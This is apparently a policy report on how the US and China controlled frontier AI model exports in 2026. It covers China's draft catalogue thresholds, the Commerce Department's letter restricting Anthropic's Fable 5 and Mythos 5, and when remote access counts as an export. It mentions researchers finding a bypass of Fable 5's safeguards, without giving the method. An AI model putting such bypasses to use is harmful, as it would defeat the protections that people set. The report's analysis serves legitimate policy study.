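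The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, makes the fullest case that government review works as a license. Conner concedes that no single step created a license, but argues that the government now sets the standard, decides who gets early access and influences the release date. He sees the June export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to any company that refuses. Two weeks after those controls, OpenAI agreed to limit its release, explaining that cooperating was the quickest way to a broad launch. That explanation is compatible with Conner's, since cooperation may have been quickest partly because companies had just seen the controls imposed on Anthropic.

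Conner worries most about abuse. Under unpublished rules, he argues, an administration could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Still, he thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Other critics want less regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach, Nolan reports.

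The administration maintains that the review is voluntary. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP. The legal forum Just Security argues that the order could not have created a permit system, because the President would have needed a statute and the order does not invoke one. That is a fair reading of the order alone, but it offers developers limited reassurance, because the Commerce Department claimed statutory authority under ECRA when it acted against Anthropic.

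*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, a commentary from NYU's Stern School of Business, is more favourable. It treats the benchmark as a first step towards a workable mandatory system, because any such system would need a government test that shows when a model has become dangerous. It considers the order a better basis for such a system than President Biden's 2023 order, but says the administration lacked the will to make the review binding. The argument is persuasive, since officials will be much better at writing a rule after they have tested several models. But it assumes that the benchmark works, and outside researchers cannot check this while both the tasks and the results are secret.

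The evidence for "licensing in practice" is strongest for GPT-5.6, where OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request and its chief executive described officials approving customers. It is weaker for Carbon, where Google said only that it was taking part. No developer is publicly known to have released a covered model over the government's objection, which would show whether the review is optional.

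A developer that cooperates gets little legal protection. Section 5 of the order rules out any enforceable right against the government, and section 3 does not protect a reviewed model from export controls. The Commerce Department could raise no objection during 30 days of testing and still send the developer a letter after the launch.

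## Scope set by several tests at once: China's draft catalogue of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued a draft catalogue of export restrictions as Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). It would restrict exports of a large model's technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. Other entries in the draft catalogue depend on the data used in training or on what AI agents can do.

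### A draft list and a duty already in force

The two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies, and gave the public until November 15 to comment. They also ordered companies to start registering exports of these technologies immediately, before the catalogue is final.

The catalogue has a prohibited part and a restricted part. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation of the previous version, companies may not export prohibited technologies "under any circumstances". They can export restricted ones with a license. The draft would prohibit 14 of the new technologies and restrict 26. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026) explains that China also has a separate system for dual-use items, so an exporter has to check both.

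The ministry had published neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue by October 28, when Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer on the proposal, checked its website. The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when:

- a company transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad;
- a company licenses the technology for use abroad;
- a foreign entity becomes the owner or controller of the technology;
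- the ministry tells a company to register.

The company reports who will receive the technology, where, for what use and at what price. Registration is not a license. Companies must register unfinished exports as well as new ones. A developer that signed a licensing deal in August and planned to deliver the weights in December would have had to register in October.

Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. These registrations give officials an early view of deals, but a Chinese developer that trains a model and keeps it on its own servers at home has no export to register. The quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024 would have covered planned training runs.

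### Compute and parameters

The draft's large-model entry, number 266504X, covers a model's weights, key checkpoints, code, architecture and training know-how. That is much broader than the US entry of 2025, which covered only weights. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of the three tests.

The compute test uses the same threshold as the US entry and would become outdated in the same way. The parameter test is easier to apply before training, because engineers normally choose a model's parameter count when they design it. A checkpoint saved on the first day of training has as many parameters as the finished model. The test could therefore cover a three-trillion-parameter model from the start of training, long before the run reaches 10^26 operations.

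The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much training a model has had. If a two-trillion-parameter model uses only 50 billion of its parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, the formula in the US rule gives:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

This model meets the parameter test while using less than a tenth of the compute threshold. A 500-billion-parameter model that uses every parameter for each of 40 trillion training tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, so it meets the compute test instead. Together the tests catch both designs, but a developer could still avoid them by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters and 9 × 10^25 operations.

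Three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, had passed two trillion parameters by October, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a magazine article on the draft. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the article places it in the global top ten, so the ranking test would cover it even though the parameter test would not.

### The ranking test

Under a note in the draft, a model counts as globally leading if it ranks in the top ten on mainstream public evaluations "at the time of export". Officials using this test don't have to forecast what models will be able to do in 2028 or decide which score is dangerous. As better models appear, older ones fall out of the top ten and the test no longer covers them.

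The test also makes some economic sense, because a control on the eleventh-best model would achieve little when foreign customers may be able to get one of the ten better ones. But several of those ten may be closed American models, which customers can use only over a network.

Rank measures a model's lead over its rivals, which may not match how dangerous the model is. If the best twelve models could all help an attacker break into a power company, the test would cover only ten of them. The commerce ministry's explanation, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), stresses attacks on critical systems and the risk of hostile groups getting the technology. A top-ten rule is better suited to protecting a national lead than to preventing those harms.

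Only the ranking test adjusts automatically. A model with two trillion parameters would still need a license after falling to fiftieth place, and as ordinary models grow, the two fixed thresholds will cover more of them. The ministry has promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but gave no timetable or formula. BIS's 2025 rule had a formula for raising its threshold, though BIS never used it.

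The result also depends on which ranking officials use, and "mainstream public evaluations" could mean any well-known list or some average of them. 观察者网's *从DeepSeek到K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3 came first on Frontend Code Arena, a ranking for one kind of web programming, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,618. A model that leads at web programming could be fifteenth at mathematics.

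Rankings also differ in what they count as a model. If a list ranks three settings of each model separately, four American models could fill the first twelve places, and a Chinese model that only those four beat would rank thirteenth.

An unreleased model has no public rank. Suppose a developer has an internal model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, that would rank third if outsiders could test it. The developer could send the weights to a partner in Dubai before launch, and none of the three tests would clearly apply. The ministry might argue that the developer should have run the public tests itself and worked out where the model would rank. That is possible for benchmarks with published questions, but a company cannot reproduce a ranking based on thousands of users' votes.

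Whether a developer releases a model before transferring its weights can matter for the same reason. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 17 and published its weights on July 27, according to 人民日报's *如何炼成全球参数最大开源模型* (2026). Those ten days gave evaluators time to rank the model before its weights went abroad. K3 is large enough to meet the parameter test anyway, but the developer of a smaller closed model could avoid being ranked by transferring the weights before release.

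| Test | Before training | Trained but unreleased | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Developer can estimate it | Developer knows it | Never falls |
| Two trillion parameters | Developer chooses it | Developer knows it | Usually fixed |
| Global top ten | Nobody knows it | No public rank | Public, but changes with each rival's release |

### Eighth at signing, twelfth at delivery

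Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has released a closed model with 1.5 trillion parameters, trained with 7 × 10^25 operations. Only its rank can bring it under the large-model entry. On March 1 it is eighth on every major list, and the developer signs a contract to install the weights on a Malaysian bank's servers. By June 1, the delivery date, rivals have released four better models and the model has fallen to twelfth.

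If the export happens when the weights leave China, the developer needs no license. The ministry supports this reading, since it describes the central question as whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. But licensing a technology for use abroad triggers registration, and the developer arguably did that on March 1. China's technology trade regulations have also long required exporters of restricted technology to get preliminary approval before they begin substantive negotiations. The developer might therefore have had to apply in February for approval of an export that needed no license by June.

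A developer could also delay delivery until its model drops out of the top ten. The ministry might not mind, because the customer would then get a model further behind the best ones.

A rise in rank is worse for the exporter. If the model is twelfth at signing and two models above it then disappear from the rankings, it becomes tenth and needs a license, although nobody has changed it. American export controls could even cause this. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, every model below it would have moved up a place in any ranking that dropped withdrawn models.

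Contracts for future models are harder still. If the developer had promised the bank every model it trains over the next three years, neither side could know in March which deliveries would need a license. The practical solution is to make each delivery conditional on getting any license it needs, which leaves the bank with an uncertain supply.

### Training data

Some entries apply to models of any size because of their training data. Chinese law treats "core data" as the most sensitive category, followed by "important data". The draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on China's core data and offered as a service, and would restrict exports of those trained on important data.

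A test based on training data suits future models well, because a developer chooses the data before training and officials don't need to predict what the model will be able to do. Such a test is much harder to check from outside, since a weights file doesn't list the data the model was trained on. The core-data entry sets no minimum amount, so one small dataset might bar the export of a very large model. The wording about offering a service leaves some doubt about whether a model used only by the developer's staff is covered.

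### Agents

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks in many steps, often using other software. 荣 lists the performance levels in the draft, any one of which would make an agent's technology restricted:

- **Planning:** the agent breaks a task into at least 20 linked steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, and completes at least 90 percent of the subtasks.
- **Cooperation:** at least 60 agents work at once, take no more than twice as long as one agent would, and reach at least 85 percent consistency.
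- **Tools:** the agent can use at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90 percent of the time, and succeeds at least 90 percent of the time when it combines three or more.

The planning threshold is lower than it looks. If an agent completes each step 90 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. The percentages also mean little without a fixed set of tasks, because almost any agent can book 20 meetings in a row, but very few could complete 20 steps of an attack on a well-defended network. The lathe maker, by contrast, has an international standard for measuring repeatability.

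A second set of conditions deals with fast decisions, and an agent must meet all of them. It must plan 20 steps ahead or run ten agents at once, control at least ten units with delays of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90 percent of people on standard game benchmarks. 荣 thinks these conditions could cover the technology behind AI players of video games such as *StarCraft II*, though not the games themselves.

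If an agent meets the performance levels and was built mainly for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work, its technology moves from the restricted part of the catalogue to the prohibited part. Two other entries apply directly to cyber skills. One would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and the other would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. These entries could cover a specialised hacking model that is too small and narrow to meet any of the large-model tests. It is less clear whether they would cover a general-purpose model that is good at both writing malicious code and finding flaws.

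玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, defends using numbers, arguing that companies then don't have to guess what regulators want. It adds that testing a model's safety costs far less than training it, so research institutes and government departments can check the risks themselves. The argument for numbers is fair for parameters, which an engineer can count, but two honest testers could get different answers for agents. Lawyers who took part in the drafting told 玉渊谭天 that companies now want clearer operating guidance.

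### Exclusions and easier routes

The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 concludes that the draft would therefore have no real effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exclusion does not cover it.

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) distinguishes models that are already open from those that developers open later. A later release would need a license, but the ministry would grant it automatically and says the export could go ahead more or less as soon as the company files. The difference is small in ordinary cases, but officials would hear about an open release beforehand, which they would not under a full exclusion like the one in the US rule of 2025.

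The draft catalogue would automatically approve publishing a restricted model's weights for anyone to download, but could require a full review for sending the same weights to one bank in Malaysia. This is odd if the aim is to contain dangerous abilities. The ministry says it wants to support open-source development, which is a reasonable industrial policy because free models win users abroad. But once the weights are public, China cannot keep them from the hostile groups the ministry warns about.

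Automatic licenses would also be available for some exports that stay under Chinese control. A company could use one to put a restricted model on its own cloud abroad, where the ministry considers the risk easier to manage, but it would need an ordinary license to install the model on a foreign customer's servers. Joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards would also qualify for automatic licenses. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models over a network, which the ministry does not count as exporting the model.

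### The talks before the draft

Chinese officials had considered much stricter rules a few months earlier. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks in June 2026 between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had a model almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws.

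The talks covered open-weight models as well as closed ones. According to FDD (2026), officials discussed simple licensing for weaker models, closer monitoring of stronger ones, and tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that by late July officials were also considering limits on foreign downloads of model weights, while still letting overseas customers use the models.

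A Chinese research team also pressed for a broader technology policy, proposing export restrictions on 63 technologies and arguing that China's system lagged behind those of the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, according to The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026). Chinese policy had concentrated on acquiring foreign technology, which made less sense once Chinese companies had technology that others wanted.

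荣 also credits the case of Manus, an agent developed in China. The company behind Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy the company for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the purchase in April 2026. The registration duty now applies when control of a listed technology passes to a foreign owner, so officials should learn of a similar sale before it is complete.

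Work on the catalogue had begun by the first half of 2026, and the lawyers who spoke to 玉渊谭天 said that officials kept changing some of the AI entries as the industry developed. Parts of an early draft evidently looked out of date within a few months. Fixed numbers in the final catalogue will have longer to go out of date.

The October draft would let the ministry refuse a license for a closed model in the global top ten, so officials could keep individual models in China as companies release them. It has no blanket rule that the strongest general-purpose models must stay in the country.

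## Scope set by naming a model: the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

The US rule of 2025 and China's draft catalogue both describe a class of models and leave each developer to work out whether its model belongs. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department instead named the models it was controlling. It told Anthropic by letter that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 now needed an export license.

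### How an is-informed letter works

The department used an is-informed letter, a notice to a single company that a particular activity now needs a license. Under section 4813(a)(15) of ECRA, the Secretary of Commerce sets up ways to notify people of a license requirement, "either individually by specific notice" or by changing a regulation. BIS lists nine provisions of the EAR that allow such notices, each for a different kind of risk, such as missiles, chemical weapons or military customers.

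The letter to Anthropic relied on section 744.22(b), in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The section lets the bureau require a license if there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence in certain countries. It does not define "unacceptable", and BIS does not have to show that anyone has diverted the item or plans to. The section gives this power to BIS, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter himself.

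A notice takes effect immediately. If the Ohio lathe is already at sea when BIS notifies the factory, the factory cannot complete the delivery until it has a license.

Officials do not have to publish the letter or invite comments, because it binds only the company that receives it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government keeps these letters private, and they often come before broader public restrictions. Privacy makes sense when officials suspect a particular foreign customer, because a public notice would warn that customer. That reason for privacy is weaker when the letter is about a chatbot open to the public.

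The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Just Security, the letters dealt with specific customers who might be involved with weapons of mass destruction. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the department had used them to block sales of advanced chips. In those cases officials knew what the product was and were worried about particular buyers or one country, whereas the Anthropic letter applied to every foreign person.

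### From release to restored access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards against misuse for hacking and went only to a few partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received approval to deploy it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

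Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), their finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12.

The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an individual license before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order included deemed exports, so it also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in San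 Francisco. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, it was to stay in force until another letter revised or rescinded it.

That sentence did not bar Americans from using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for all users, including those in the United States.

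Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, and the two sides then talked almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick wrote in a second letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

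The second letter removed the license requirement for the organisations on an attached list, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Lutnick wrote, "I reserve the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", and kept the power to change the list "at any time". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* said it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

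Lutnick ended the restrictions on June 30. He cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models and announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the administration's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious bypass, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Anthropic refused, and he described the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export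 controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" and said its response had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown, described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it uncovered as minor and already known. The company later tested other models on the same material and reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The Amazon report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

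Anthropic's comparison is fairly good evidence because it names the models and others could repeat the test. The administration has published nothing comparable. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and its test covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. A hostile intelligence service might have got more by pushing the same technique further.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company could therefore largely fix the problem in about two weeks. This makes the administration's request for a fix look reasonable, but it raises the question of how long officials waited before sending the letter. Reuters reported that the administration contacted Anthropic on the same Friday. If that was the first contact, the company had only hours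 to respond.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and researchers sided with Anthropic in an open letter on June 14. The signatories, who included people from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, called the ban "dangerous" and said it was hurting efforts to protect the internet from attacks, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). Their letter is some evidence that the ban does harm, because defenders use such models to find flaws before attackers do. It is weaker evidence about how serious the bypass was, since the signatories may not have seen all the information the government had.

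BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. When a member asked about Jassy, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such evaluations are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap. But without the evaluation, nobody outside the government can tell how large a gap officials thought they had found.

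### Ten countries and every foreign person

Section 744.22 has a much narrower subject than the letter. It applies to military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and in BIS's two country groups for embargoes and support for terrorism. In the February 2025 version, the agencies it names in those groups belong to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, bringing the total to ten countries.

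A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. Other government intelligence agencies fall under a different section. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, producing, operating or repairing certain military items in support of such an organisation. A GRU officer who used Fable 5 to break into a power company would be a covered user, even if the break-in involved no military item and so was not a covered use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department never explained in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

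The government can make a practical case for extending the license requirement beyond the ten countries. A GRU officer can open an account through a front company in Brazil, and Anthropic could not verify who its users were. A requirement limited to Russia might therefore have stopped only Russians who did not hide their identity. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis.

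Semafor reported another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Section 744.22(b) fits that concern well because it covers items that might pass from an acceptable recipient to a forbidden one. But officials could have addressed it by requiring a license only for that company.

The broader argument would make the country list almost meaningless. Someone in a listed country could get access to nearly any online product through a third country, so BIS could use the section to control nearly any product everywhere. The section also refers to requiring a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers", which does not naturally describe every transaction with every foreign person. The argument is weakest for Anthropic's own staff. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco, for example, is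 a known person with an employment record, and Canada is not on the list. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person.

BIS also reviews license applications under this section with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for sales to the GRU, but on its face the presumption would also have applied to a Canadian hospital that wanted to use Fable 5. The letter told Anthropic how to apply for licenses but did not make approval likely.

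The department's other ground was section 4817(b)(1), which lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 4817 is not limited to particular countries, but this power covers only technology that agencies have already identified through a joint process. Section 744.22(b) requires no such process but is limited to particular countries. A court would have to decide whether the department can use each power to make up for the limits of the other.

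Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that no such review was required. For is-informed letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for licenses, which the State, Defense and Energy Departments also review. This is a fair reading of section 744.22(b), which mentions no other agency. But ECRA requires the Secretary to consult those departments in setting up the process for individual notices, though arguably not before sending each one.

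Kessler's answer works less well for section 4817 and its joint process. Four House members, two from each party, had already raised this in a June letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process.

### What a letter can do about later models

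A letter avoids the forecasting problem in the 2025 rule because officials can wait until a particular model worries them. It is also faster than a new regulation, which can take months. This letter came three days after the release, and the department could narrow the control after two weeks without amending any regulation.

Knowing about the model early did not help much in this case. Officials had tested Fable 5 before its release but acted only when Amazon's researchers found something new. In principle, the department could send a letter before a model is released if the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 revealed a problem. This would be much better than recalling a product from the public, though it depends on the developer submitting the model for review.

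A letter also covers only the models it names. According to Harvard Law Review, this one applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which the company says could find the same flaws. GPT-5.5 also stayed available. A successor such as Fable 5.2 would presumably have needed its own letter. The House members asked whether the worrying ability was unique to one developer, and whether the department had evaluated every model against the same standard. At the time, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

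Suppose another developer was planning a July release and wanted to avoid the same treatment as Anthropic. Press reports named two models and two legal provisions, but the developer could not tell from them what had made the models unacceptable. If the problem was the models' underlying hacking ability, the developer should have tested its own model for that ability and perhaps held it back. If the problem was Anthropic's response, the developer would have been safest withdrawing a model as soon as officials asked.

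The most troubling possibility was that any successful bypass would be enough to trigger controls. Anthropic warned that such a standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments", since it doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant. Reddie agrees that full resistance is not yet possible. The government never announced a standard that strict, and the settlement suggests that it did not want perfection, but other developers still had to guess how much resistance officials would accept.

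In August, five senators wrote to the administration asking how it would distinguish isolated bypasses, problems a company can fix, and abilities that create an unacceptable risk (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns, but argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. As evidence, they noted that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown, though this is only suggestive because share prices move for many reasons. Unpredictable restrictions more directly harm a foreign customer that builds its business on a US model and cannot tell whether it will have the model next week. Some European lawmakers drew a similar lesson and called Washington's power over access a "kill switch", according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

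At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models eventually, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

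Anthropic has proposed filling the gap with a scale for how serious a bypass is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current version rates a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. An outside body would need to do the scoring, because developers have an interest in low scores for their own products. But a published scale would at least give the next developer something to check before a release.

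### The promise about future models

The two later letters extended the government's influence beyond the models in the first one. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for the Covered Models", meaning Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Four days later, according to the letter quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic had agreed to work on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". It had also agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, and to tell the government about malicious activity.

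The commitment on releases covers models that Anthropic has not yet trained. It applies to them because Anthropic makes them, with no threshold for compute, ability or rank. No export regulation that BIS was enforcing at the time described such models, and the department would have struggled to write one that did. The department instead restricted two existing products and got a promise about later ones as part of the settlement.

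The promise to "work diligently" on releases might mean briefing officials or waiting for their approval. Anthropic's list of commitments, published the same day, is more specific. The company will give government partners early access to models "that materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security", so that they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It will also assign staff to help the testers, share information about serious bypasses quickly, and provide computing power for joint research. Anthropic describes part of this as a continuation of earlier work with the government.

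This brings back a scope test, which Anthropic itself applies. The test is wider than the executive order's benchmark because "national security" could include biological weapons as well as hacking. It may be narrower in another respect, because if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Anthropic could argue that its own did not advance the frontier.

The timing also leaves a gap, because Lutnick's letter refers to releases and Anthropic promises access before broad release. If Anthropic finished a model next spring that was better than Mythos 5 at attacking networks, but let only its own staff use it and never planned to release it, officials might learn nothing about it under either document. This case is realistic because Anthropic kept internal models unreleased later in 2026.

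Sobhan reports that Lutnick kept the option of restoring the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Using that power to enforce the promise about future models would be legally awkward, because section 744.22(b) requires a risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in a listed country. Releasing a new model without consulting anyone would break the promise, but it would not show that Fable 5 had become more likely to reach the GRU. The department would do better to send a letter about the new model, but it would then need a new finding of risk, just as it would if there were no agreement.

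Anthropic has strong reasons to cooperate whatever the legal position. A funding round in May had valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed for a stock market listing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that the listing could suffer if the government might switch off the company's models at any time. That pressure makes it hard to call the agreement purely voluntary. But even before the dispute, Anthropic had supported government power to block unsafe models. Its complaint in June was that such a power should come from a statute with a fair and transparent process, and the settlement did not provide one.

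The senators also asked what legal authority the administration relies on when it asks a developer to change a model, especially when officials present an export control as the alternative, and how it records such requests. These questions are fair even if the June agreement was a good one. A regulation on future models would have a public text that developers could read and courts could review, while most of what the public knows about this agreement comes from a few sentences of a letter in the press.

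By September, Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he said, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). But the agreement does not bind other developers. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that any developer that stayed outside the executive order's process was now aware that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models.

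## When access to an unreleased model counts as an export

In its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department required a license even for a foreign person who only typed questions into Fable 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of export control law, aimed at the "mere usage" of a model. This also matters for unreleased models because developers often let foreign staff, chosen customers and government testers use a model before its release, and most of them never receive the weights.

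Under BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, an act can be an export without needing a license. Since BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the Commerce Control List has had no entry for frontier model weights, so a US developer can usually export them without a license unless a letter or a restriction on the destination, recipient or use applies. But the definition of an export limits what any future entry or letter can cover.

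| How a foreign person gets access | Export under BIS's published rules and opinions? | Export under the theory of the June letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer copies weights to a data center abroad | Yes, unless they stay encrypted | Yes |
| Foreign engineer in the US handles source code or weights | Yes for source code, and for weights if they are technology | Yes |
| The same engineer only queries the model | Probably not | Yes |
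| Foreign customer uses the model over a network | Probably not | Yes |
| Foreign government institute tests it over a network | Probably not | Yes |
| Developer publishes the weights | Not once they are public | The letter did not address this |

### Copying weights abroad

Copying weights to a server in Dublin is an export even if the developer owns the server and employs everyone who works there.

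Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to a federal standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) gives the example of a company that backs up its emails on a foreign server. A developer could likewise keep an encrypted backup of an unreleased model in Dublin, and staff there would not count as having received the model just because they could access the encrypted file.

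The exception is less useful to a developer that wants to run the model in Dublin, because it covers only sending, taking and storing the weights, and the server has to decrypt them to run the model. The developer could argue that it is both the sender and the recipient, which the rule allows, and that no foreign person sees the decrypted weights. This argument is reasonable while only American staff hold the key. If the developer gives the key to an Irish administrator, knowing that this will release the weights, it needs the same permission it would need to give her the weights.

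### Foreign staff in American laboratories

The deemed-export rule counts a release of technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release can be a spoken or written exchange, or an inspection that reveals the technology or source code.

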